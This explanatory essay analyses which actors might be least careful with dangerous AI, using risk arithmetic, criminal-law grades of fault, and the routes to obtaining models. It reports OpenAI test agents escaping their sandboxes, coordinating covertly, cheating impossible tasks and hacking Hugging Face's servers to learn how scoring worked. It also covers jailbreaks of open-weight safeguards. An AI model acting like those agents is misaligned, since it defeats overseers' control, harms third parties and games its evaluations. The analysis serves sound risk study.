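# Who would be least careful with dangerous AI: startups, ideologues, hobbyists, criminals and apocalyptic movements

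## Why the least careful actor matters

Dangerous AI is AI that could cause a catastrophe or help decisively in causing one. Companies, governments and private individuals differ widely in how much speed, money or capability they would give up to make a catastrophe less likely. Carelessness with most products mainly hurts the firm and its customers, but carelessness with dangerous AI could harm everybody, including people who had taken every precaution. The conduct of the least careful actor may therefore matter more than that of the average one.

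How much harm counts as a catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on an equivalent scale. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Bias may have inflated these estimates, and the financial threshold is rather low, since one bad hurricane can exceed it and countries recover from hurricanes. The case for worrying about the least careful actor rests on catastrophes from which there is no recovery.

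Such harm could come from loss of control or from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers altered a system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were designs, far from usable weapons, but generating them took only a small change to the system.

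Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the AI systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, such as working unsupervised for long periods and resisting attempts to shut them down. They also found that experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. Their evidence stopped in December 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Loss of control can overlap with misuse, because someone might set an AI system loose on purpose.

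A developer has already held back a model because of what people might do with it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that in tests the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company still rated the risk of catastrophe as low, so the decision is an example of restraint but doesn't prove that dangerous AI in the full sense had arrived.

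The restraint was also brief. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a public model of the same class, though it had earlier held that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) by the news site Axios. The public version, Fable 5, had new protections, while a small group of defenders received the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with some of them lifted. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded review of AI companies. By November the split was routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers Fable to all users and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

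### Frontier models, open weights and safeguards

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. The public does not always know how capable the most advanced models are. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement also warns that "American labs are not the only research labs," which bears directly on who the least careful actor might be.

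A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own computers, and customers send in requests. The weights of an open-weight model can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. This lets researchers with little money study the model, speakers of small languages adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patients' data to anyone. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A website can take down its copy, which will deter casual users, but the copies already downloaded will still work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

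The difference matters because of safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or report dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a less capable model answers when a user of Fable 5 asks about certain risky topics. Anthropic set the trigger cautiously, accepting that it would sometimes catch harmless requests, and it fired on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users can still sometimes defeat safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into pieces that look harmless, but the developer of a closed model can watch for this and respond. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train the refusals away on a machine that no developer monitors.

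A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Typically, the company promises that if a model passes a certain threshold, it will apply certain protections before going further. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and most of what these documents contain remains voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published none, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The frameworks also do not account for everything a company does. Anthropic noted that its framework had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

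### The arithmetic of a single failure

Suppose a research team develops a model with strong biological abilities and wants to publish the weights to speed up medicine. Every other team with a similar model thinks this is too dangerous, but one release is enough to make the model available to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar case to argue that when many actors hold a powerful technology, the least risk-averse of them may decide the outcome for everyone. The team in their example means well, but if it has misjudged and someone builds a weapon with the model, the release can't be undone.

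A little probability theory makes the point exact. Let there be n actors, and let p1 be the chance that the first of them causes an irreversible catastrophe within some fixed period, p2 the chance that the second does, and so on. The first actor avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p1. The world escapes only if every actor avoids it, and if the actors' failures are independent of one another, the chance of escape is the product of all these terms. The chance of catastrophe is whatever remains:

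1 − (1−p1)(1−p2)…(1−pn)

Suppose nine of ten developers are careful and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the tenth has a 10% chance. The chance that all nine avoid a catastrophe is 0.999^9, or about 0.991. Multiplying by the tenth developer's 0.9 gives 0.892, which leaves a 10.8% chance of catastrophe. Without the tenth developer, it would be 0.9%. If the nine eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only to 10%, but if the tenth halved its risk, the total would fall to 5.9%.

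The figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But the pattern does not depend much on them, or on the assumption of independence, which is certainly false. Developers copy one another's methods, so they may share mistakes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the safety of different actors' systems can be correlated even when the actors do not coordinate. However the failures overlap, the chance of at least one is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks. For the ten developers, that means between 10% and 10.9%.

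The risk also depends on how many developers there are. A hundred developers, each as careful as the nine, would together run a 9.5% risk, nearly as much as the single careless one. Carlsmith expects that once some actors can build a dangerous system, more and more will be able to, unless someone works to prevent it. Even if many of them are cautious enough, some plausibly will not be.

The risk each actor poses also changes as the actors respond to one another. A developer that sees a careless rival pulling ahead may cut its own precautions, perhaps reasoning that its system would still be the safer of the two. If it keeps its precautions, the rival may end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith describes both possibilities but notes that responsible actors may also tend to have more resources and talent, which would help them compete with careless rivals.

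Someone might run a 10% risk of ruining the world because they believe the risk is lower. AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme, lists misjudgment first among the reasons some actors would deploy a dangerous system, and it requires no malice. Another reason is that the gains and losses fall on different people. Whoever deploys first by cutting corners may get all of the benefit and bear only a small share of the added danger. The same imbalance discourages care, since a developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability bears the delay itself, while the added safety benefits society at large.

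All this rests on two assumptions, that one failure is enough and that others cannot contain it. Both are open to doubt.

Suppose instead that irreversible damage requires two separate failures in the same period. With the same ten developers, and again treating their failures as independent, the chance of catastrophe drops from 10.8% to about 0.09%. The tenth developer can no longer cause a catastrophe unless one of the careful nine also fails, so improving the nine becomes as valuable as improving the tenth. AI Safety Fundamentals describes one intermediate case, in which many businesses, though only a small fraction of the total, deploy moderately capable systems with harmful aims and humanity gradually loses control. The danger in that case comes from a careless minority, but no single member of it is decisive.

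Containing failures would also lower the risk. If the rest of the world could stop nine in ten failures before they became irreversible, the 10.8% would fall to 1.1%. Making the tenth developer as careful as the other nine would achieve about the same reduction, but containment requires only the defenders' cooperation. Whether defenders could stop that many failures depends on the type of harm. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know of it, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. Disease is harder to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which concludes that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

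People also learn from near misses, which the formula leaves out. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, considers a related case in which one company runs many AI systems and shuts them all down the first time it catches one attempting something catastrophic. Catastrophe then follows only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches any. A visible failure by one careless actor might likewise frighten the others, or their governments, into stopping. The comparison is limited because no authority can shut down everyone's systems, and copies of an open-weight model would still exist even if everyone agreed to stop.

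### Who might be the least careful

An actor's risk in the formula is the chance of getting hold of a dangerous model multiplied by the chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Someone who would cause a catastrophe half the time, but has only one chance in a thousand of obtaining the model, contributes 0.05%, which is less than one of the careful developers contributes. An actor can get a dangerous model in four ways, each with its own costs and delays: train one, download one whose developer has released the weights, rent access to a closed model as an ordinary customer, or steal one by breaking into a developer's computers or through an insider or a leak.

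These actors differ in both motives and resources. Startups short of money may skip precautions. Some founders reject caution on principle, including adherents of effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 which holds that AI should develop as fast as possible without central restraint. Some large firms have plenty of money and computing power, but their leaders think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. Hobbyists remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share the results. Other people, sometimes just out of curiosity, set loose autonomous agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal without a person approving each step. Criminal groups want money and usually want the world to survive, but a few movements want it to end. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring that about. Some of these actors would be careless and miss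 the danger, some would be reckless and knowingly take the risk, and some would be malicious and want the harm.

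## Careless, reckless and malicious actors

Criminal law grades wrongdoers by what they wanted and what they knew. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a template for US states, defines four grades of fault. People cause a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their actions are practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Both recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation.

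A malicious actor wants the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Malice therefore corresponds to purpose in the Model Penal Code. A group that will release a virus unless a government pays is malicious, since under the Code a conditional purpose is still a purpose. The word needs a definition because lawyers have used it loosely. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop "maliciously" because it had no fixed meaning.

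A reckless actor knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The term here also covers an actor who knows that harm is almost certain, which the Code calls "knowledge" and the law treats as worse than recklessness. A careless actor fails to notice a risk that a reasonable actor in the same position would notice. Carelessness here is broader than the Code's negligence because it includes ordinary lapses.

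The legal scheme fits AI poorly in places. Courts use the grades after the event to decide how much blame someone deserves, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A careless firm with a powerful model may be far more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malicious loner with a laptop. The Code also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "substantial", though a 1% chance of killing everyone matters far more than a 1% chance of denting a car. The standard of care is unsettled too. Few people know how a reasonable developer of dangerous AI behaves, whereas jurors know roughly how a reasonable driver does. A developer that does what all its rivals do can therefore claim to be reasonable even if all of them are taking too much risk.

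Autonomous agents cause a further difficulty because the Code defines an act as a bodily movement and recognises only human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations as "persons". If an agent breaks into a computer, any fault must lie in an earlier human decision, such as starting the agent or leaving it running. In a large company, one person may make that decision while another knows why it is dangerous.

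### Hard cases

A founder who sincerely believes that advanced AI poses no danger is not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and section 2.04 of the Code makes a mistake a defence when it rules out the required state of mind. Whether the founder is careless depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would have noticed. A founder who has heard serious researchers' warnings and never considered them is careless. Given how much experts disagree, one who has studied the warnings and reached a defensible contrary view may not be at fault at all, but is just as dangerous if that view is wrong.

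A different founder suspects that a new model could help design a biological weapon and cancels the tests that would settle the question. The founder cannot plead ignorance, because under the Code a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. The founder is therefore reckless. A founder with a weaker suspicion could also be reckless, since recklessness requires only conscious disregard of a substantial risk. A founder who never thought to run the tests would be careless instead.

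A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and builds anyway knows of the risk, so whether building is reckless depends on the justification. Building reduces the danger, and is not reckless, if it stops a rival who would otherwise build the same system at a 20% risk. But if the rival builds too and the two risks are independent, the founder raises the total risk from 20% to 28%. Someone who stands to profit is badly placed to judge whether the rival would stop, and the founder is reckless to build without good evidence that it would.

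A seller of hacking tools may know that buyers will do harm and care only about the money. If the buyers pay in advance, the seller gains nothing from the attack itself and does not want it. This seller is reckless, though it is an extreme case because the harm is practically certain. A seller who takes a share of the ransom is malicious, because the harm is the means of making the profit. The same actor can also be classified differently for different harms. A developer that gives a model to millions of people may be practically certain that somebody will use it for fraud but have no idea whether anyone could use it to cause a catastrophe.

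### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that the agents had instructions to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

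Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off virtual computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to cheat to get the right answers, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring program would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

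According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage was far from catastrophic, but this was a small case of loss of control, and OpenAI did not know about it for several days.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges at least recklessness. He says OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored obvious signs that agents had already escaped (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are so far only allegations, and because the suit is civil, it does not depend on the Code's grades of fault.

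According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure the models' full abilities and decide what protection a public version would need. Most of the activity came from a prototype that it never meant to release. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later found its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These findings defend OpenAI's products better than its testing, because the company had a working monitor and did not use it on the agents that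 most needed watching.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so the company did not act maliciously. Whether it was careless or reckless depends on who knew what. By OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym test were using a store of software packages as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, closed the holes they had found and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On July 8, agents found another way out.

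The decision of June 27 comes closest to recklessness, since the staff knew that agents were probing the network and let them continue. Restarting the tests looks more like carelessness, because the responders had repaired the faults they knew about and apparently thought that was enough. The company looks reckless given everything its staff collectively knew, but most of the individuals look careless. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Nearly all the evidence about the staff comes from OpenAI itself, because METR studied the agents' behaviour and not the company's internal investigation.

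### The unilateralist's curse

A catastrophe can happen even if no one is careless, reckless or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most members may see this, but anyone who overrates the benefit enough will go ahead. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will make this mistake.

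The philosophers illustrate this with a simple model. Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an actor's error is below x. An actor holds back if the error is too small to make the action look good, which happens with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

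1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single actor will then go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors, the probability that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. This happens even though nobody is biased and the average estimate is about right, because the action goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero.

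One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England in 1859, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many people at the time could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The research team in the earlier example, which publishes its model to speed up medicine, could make the same kind of mistake.

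Such a team would be making the mistake of treating its own estimate of the risks and benefits as if nobody else had made one. If several competent groups have the same model and none has released it, their restraint is evidence that release is a bad idea. A team that knows about the other groups and ignores them starts to look careless, even if it made its own estimate carefully. It would still not be malicious or reckless, because it wants to help and believes, perhaps with good grounds, that the benefits justify the risk.

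Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They might share their reasoning or defer to the group. If they can't communicate, they can each ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of two should go ahead only if the action looks better than neutral by about half a standard deviation of the error. In a group of four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

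In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much in ordinary life, because society often copes with over-optimistic individuals and even benefits from them. Most entrepreneurs overrate their ideas, yet the economy needs people to try. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. But Armstrong thinks the curse is serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. Unlike with the malaria drug, no later trial can undo the release of an open-weight model.

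*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history gives little support to conformity, and it quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is strong where society can survive the mistakes, but history is weak evidence about irreversible mistakes because the historical record cannot include one that ended history.

The curse can also work in reverse. If an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member of the group can block it, even when it would do good. The argument therefore supports deferring to the group, which is not always the cautious choice. For example, if an agreement to pause AI development needed every developer's signature, the developer that saw the least danger could block it, and deferring to the group would mean signing.

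The model's main weakness is again that it assumes developers judge independently. If they share misjudgments, twenty of them may behave more like five. But real developers stand to profit from going ahead, which makes rash action more likely, and the model leaves this out.

### Counting actors as well as weapons

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that researchers have paid too much attention to dangerous technologies and too little to the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two imagined worlds to illustrate why the number of dangerous agents matters as much as the number of weapons. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy it, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can reach it. World B seems safer if only weapons and access are considered, but its inhabitants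 are psychopaths, while those of World A are peace-lovers.

But Torres admits that good character does not seem to prevent errors. Torres imagines that 500 people have access to a "doomsday button" and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that at least one of them will do so in a decade is about 99%. World A, where almost everyone has such a button, would probably not last long, however kind its people were. In *Agential Risks*, a longer paper, Torres (2016) argues that far more people might cause such a disaster by accident than on purpose. A few would want to cause one for religious, ecological or personal reasons, but most terrorists need the world to survive to achieve their aims.

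The risk from a class of actors depends on how many there are and on three chances: that each actor gets access to a dangerous model, that an actor with access tries to cause a catastrophe or makes a serious error, and that the attempt or error leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying these chances gives the risk per actor. The formula for at least one failure then gives the risk from the whole class, again assuming independence. The figures below are invented.

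| Class of actor | Number | Access | Tries or errs | Leads to catastrophe | Risk per actor | Risk from the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms | 10 | 100% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Would-be destroyers, access rare | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| Would-be destroyers, access common | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 1% | 0.5% | 99.3% |

When access is rare, the ten firms are about five times as dangerous as the thousand people who want to destroy the world. When half of those people have access, each of them is exactly as dangerous as one firm, but there are a hundred times as many of them, so catastrophe is almost certain. Their motives and skill are the same in both cases. Firms that train their own models already have access, so reducing the risk from them means preventing errors or containing the results.

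The 99.3% is misleading, however, because it assumes that each person gets access independently. Would-be destroyers would probably get a dangerous model through a single release, when a developer publishes the weights or a thief leaks them, and all thousand could then have it at once. If "50% access" means an even chance of one such release, the total risk is about 50%, because half the time nobody gets the model. By the same reasoning, the 1% risk in the middle row falls to about 0.1%.

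The chances of success may be linked as well. Perhaps the 1% reflects doubt about whether the model's weapon designs work at all. They would then work for everyone or for no one, so a thousand attempts would be no more likely to produce a success than one. Combined with an even chance of a single release, this would lower the total from 99.3% to 0.5%, even though the individual figures are the same as in the bottom row of the table. Attempts also affect one another, since a failed attack might alert the police to the rest or teach the next group what to avoid.

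Even for a single actor, the three chances may be connected. If a thousand people each have, on average, a 0.1% chance of getting the model, about one of them will get it. If that person is a random member of the group, their chance of success is 1%. But stealing a model and using it to cause a catastrophe both take technical skill, so whoever steals it is likely to be among the most capable of the thousand.

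## Who could obtain a dangerous model

Few actors have the money, chips and skilled staff to train a frontier model, but downloading or renting one requires little of any of these. A group that could never build a dangerous model might therefore still get one within months of its first appearance.

### Training

The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because costs that rose 3.5-fold a year would have grown more than fiftyfold since GPT-4. Developers disclose little about their spending, so all such estimates are rough.

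The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but about $500 million on the final runs behind its released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.

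A company that follows the leaders can skip some of those experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours or simply learning that something is possible. If followers do save this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research computing budgets than of OpenAI's, where they took 10%. Two Chinese developers provide a comparison over about a year. MiniMax spent roughly $32 million of its $141 million on final runs (23%), and Z.ai spent roughly $27 million of its $216 million (12%). Z.ai's share was barely higher than OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

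Money does not remove every obstacle to developing a dangerous model. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has only 7% of that capacity. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4, according to an older Epoch AI study, and anyone who bought the chips would still have to recruit such people.

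Matching the frontier therefore gets harder every year, but matching any particular past model gets easier. Suppose a capability costs C dollars to train today, an actor can spend B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years the capability costs C/k^t. The actor can afford it when that figure has fallen to B, so the waiting time in years is

t = ln(C/B) / ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that costs $500 million today and an actor with $1 million, the wait is about 5.7 years if costs fall threefold a year (k = 3) and 2.7 years if they fall tenfold (k = 10). A hobbyist with $10,000 would wait 9.8 or 4.7 years. Doubling the budget saves less than eight months in the slower case and less than four in the faster one, so the speed of the fall matters a good deal more than whether the actor is somewhat richer or poorer. If the actor also had to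 repeat all the experiments, at a total cost of $5 billion, it would wait another two years or one year respectively.

Nobody knows k well. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by 49% a year. If nothing else improved, k would be 1.49 and the actor with $1 million would wait almost 16 years. For k to reach 3, better training methods would also have to halve the cost every year. For k to reach 10, they would have to divide it by almost seven every year.

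One comparison in Epoch AI's data suggests that a capable follower can do at least that well. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, and by Epoch's estimates it took about eleven times as much computation to train, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. But Moonshot employed experienced staff and could learn from other companies' work, so an amateur with the same budget would have done much worse.

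### Downloading

The waiting time hardly matters if somebody else publishes the weights. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 in Epoch AI's index. The average was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

For hacking, the best evidence comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a delay of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February but only as good overall as one from December. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate of the delay, reported by Barry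 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, is longer for hacking than for general capability. Whether the delay is longer for hacking depends on the tests, but every 2026 estimate is well under a year.

Measuring the delay in months can understate the difference in ability, because the leaders sometimes improve suddenly. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, shortly before the company planned to publish its weights. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best US models got as far as step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 only to step 11.

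Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the averages don't show. The two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and the simulation favored attackers. They started with access to the network, a path to the end had been deliberately built in, and there were no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses if somebody directs it and gets it into the network first.

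Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best models did in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

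The testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A weaker model that complies may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

A stronger open-weight model arrived within weeks. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude. They also write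 that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help, though Epoch AI's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Even so, an ability that Anthropic thought too risky for general sale in April was available in some form to anyone by the end of the summer.

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, although users can rent those by the hour. Smaller ones run on home computers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less.

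### Renting

Renting access to a model is cheap and getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

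The price falls fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall fall of five- to tenfold a year. Neither figure is much direct evidence about dangerous abilities. The five benchmarks behind the 13-fold estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, *The plunging price of thought*, 2026).

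The 13 should not be used as k in the waiting-time formula, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of using a model, while k describes the cost of training one. The two can move in opposite directions. A developer can make a small model perform like a large one by training it on far more data, which raises the cost of training but makes every later answer cheaper. Competition may also push prices down without making training cheaper. Somebody has to pay for the training before anyone can rent the model, and renters benefit from that investment without having to raise the money themselves.

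Price is no longer much of an obstacle to most misuse. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two both Chinese open-weight models.

People who rent access to a model are subject to the provider's safeguards, and the provider can close their accounts or, as with Mythos, accept only approved customers. These controls work only while no one else has the weights. Once the weights are public, any company with servers can rent out the model under looser rules, and a customer rejected by one host can try another.

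### Stealing and copying

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to pay to train it. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives, so an insider could carry them out of the building or an intruder could copy them over a network. Running the model would still take servers and some technical skill. A state or a well-organised criminal group is better placed to steal and run a model than a hobbyist, but others could get it too if the thieves publish it or someone steals it from them.

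Theft, unlike the other routes, can also expose unreleased models. Developers test their strongest systems internally before customers can rent or download them. A thief could therefore get a more dangerous model than any yet released to the public, without the monitoring that a commercial version would have.

A developer can also copy a model through its answers. In this method, called distillation, the developer sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because the web is full of AI-generated text, which could have had the same effect.

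The copy may be worse than the original. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the leading US models. That would make sense if safeguards had kept dangerous answers out of the material Moonshot could collect, but no test has shown that they did. Distillation also requires access to the original's answers, so an outsider cannot use it on a model that its developer keeps private.

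### Whether a few months' delay makes the world safe

A model's danger may not depend on how it ranks against other models. Suppose a certain level of biological skill is enough to help a small group start a pandemic. A model that reaches this level two years after the leaders is just as useful to the group, even if the leaders' models have since improved. If costs keep falling, even an actor with little money will eventually be able to build a model that crosses any fixed threshold. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 tens to hundreds of models will have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, an amount that regulators have used to single out the most powerful models.

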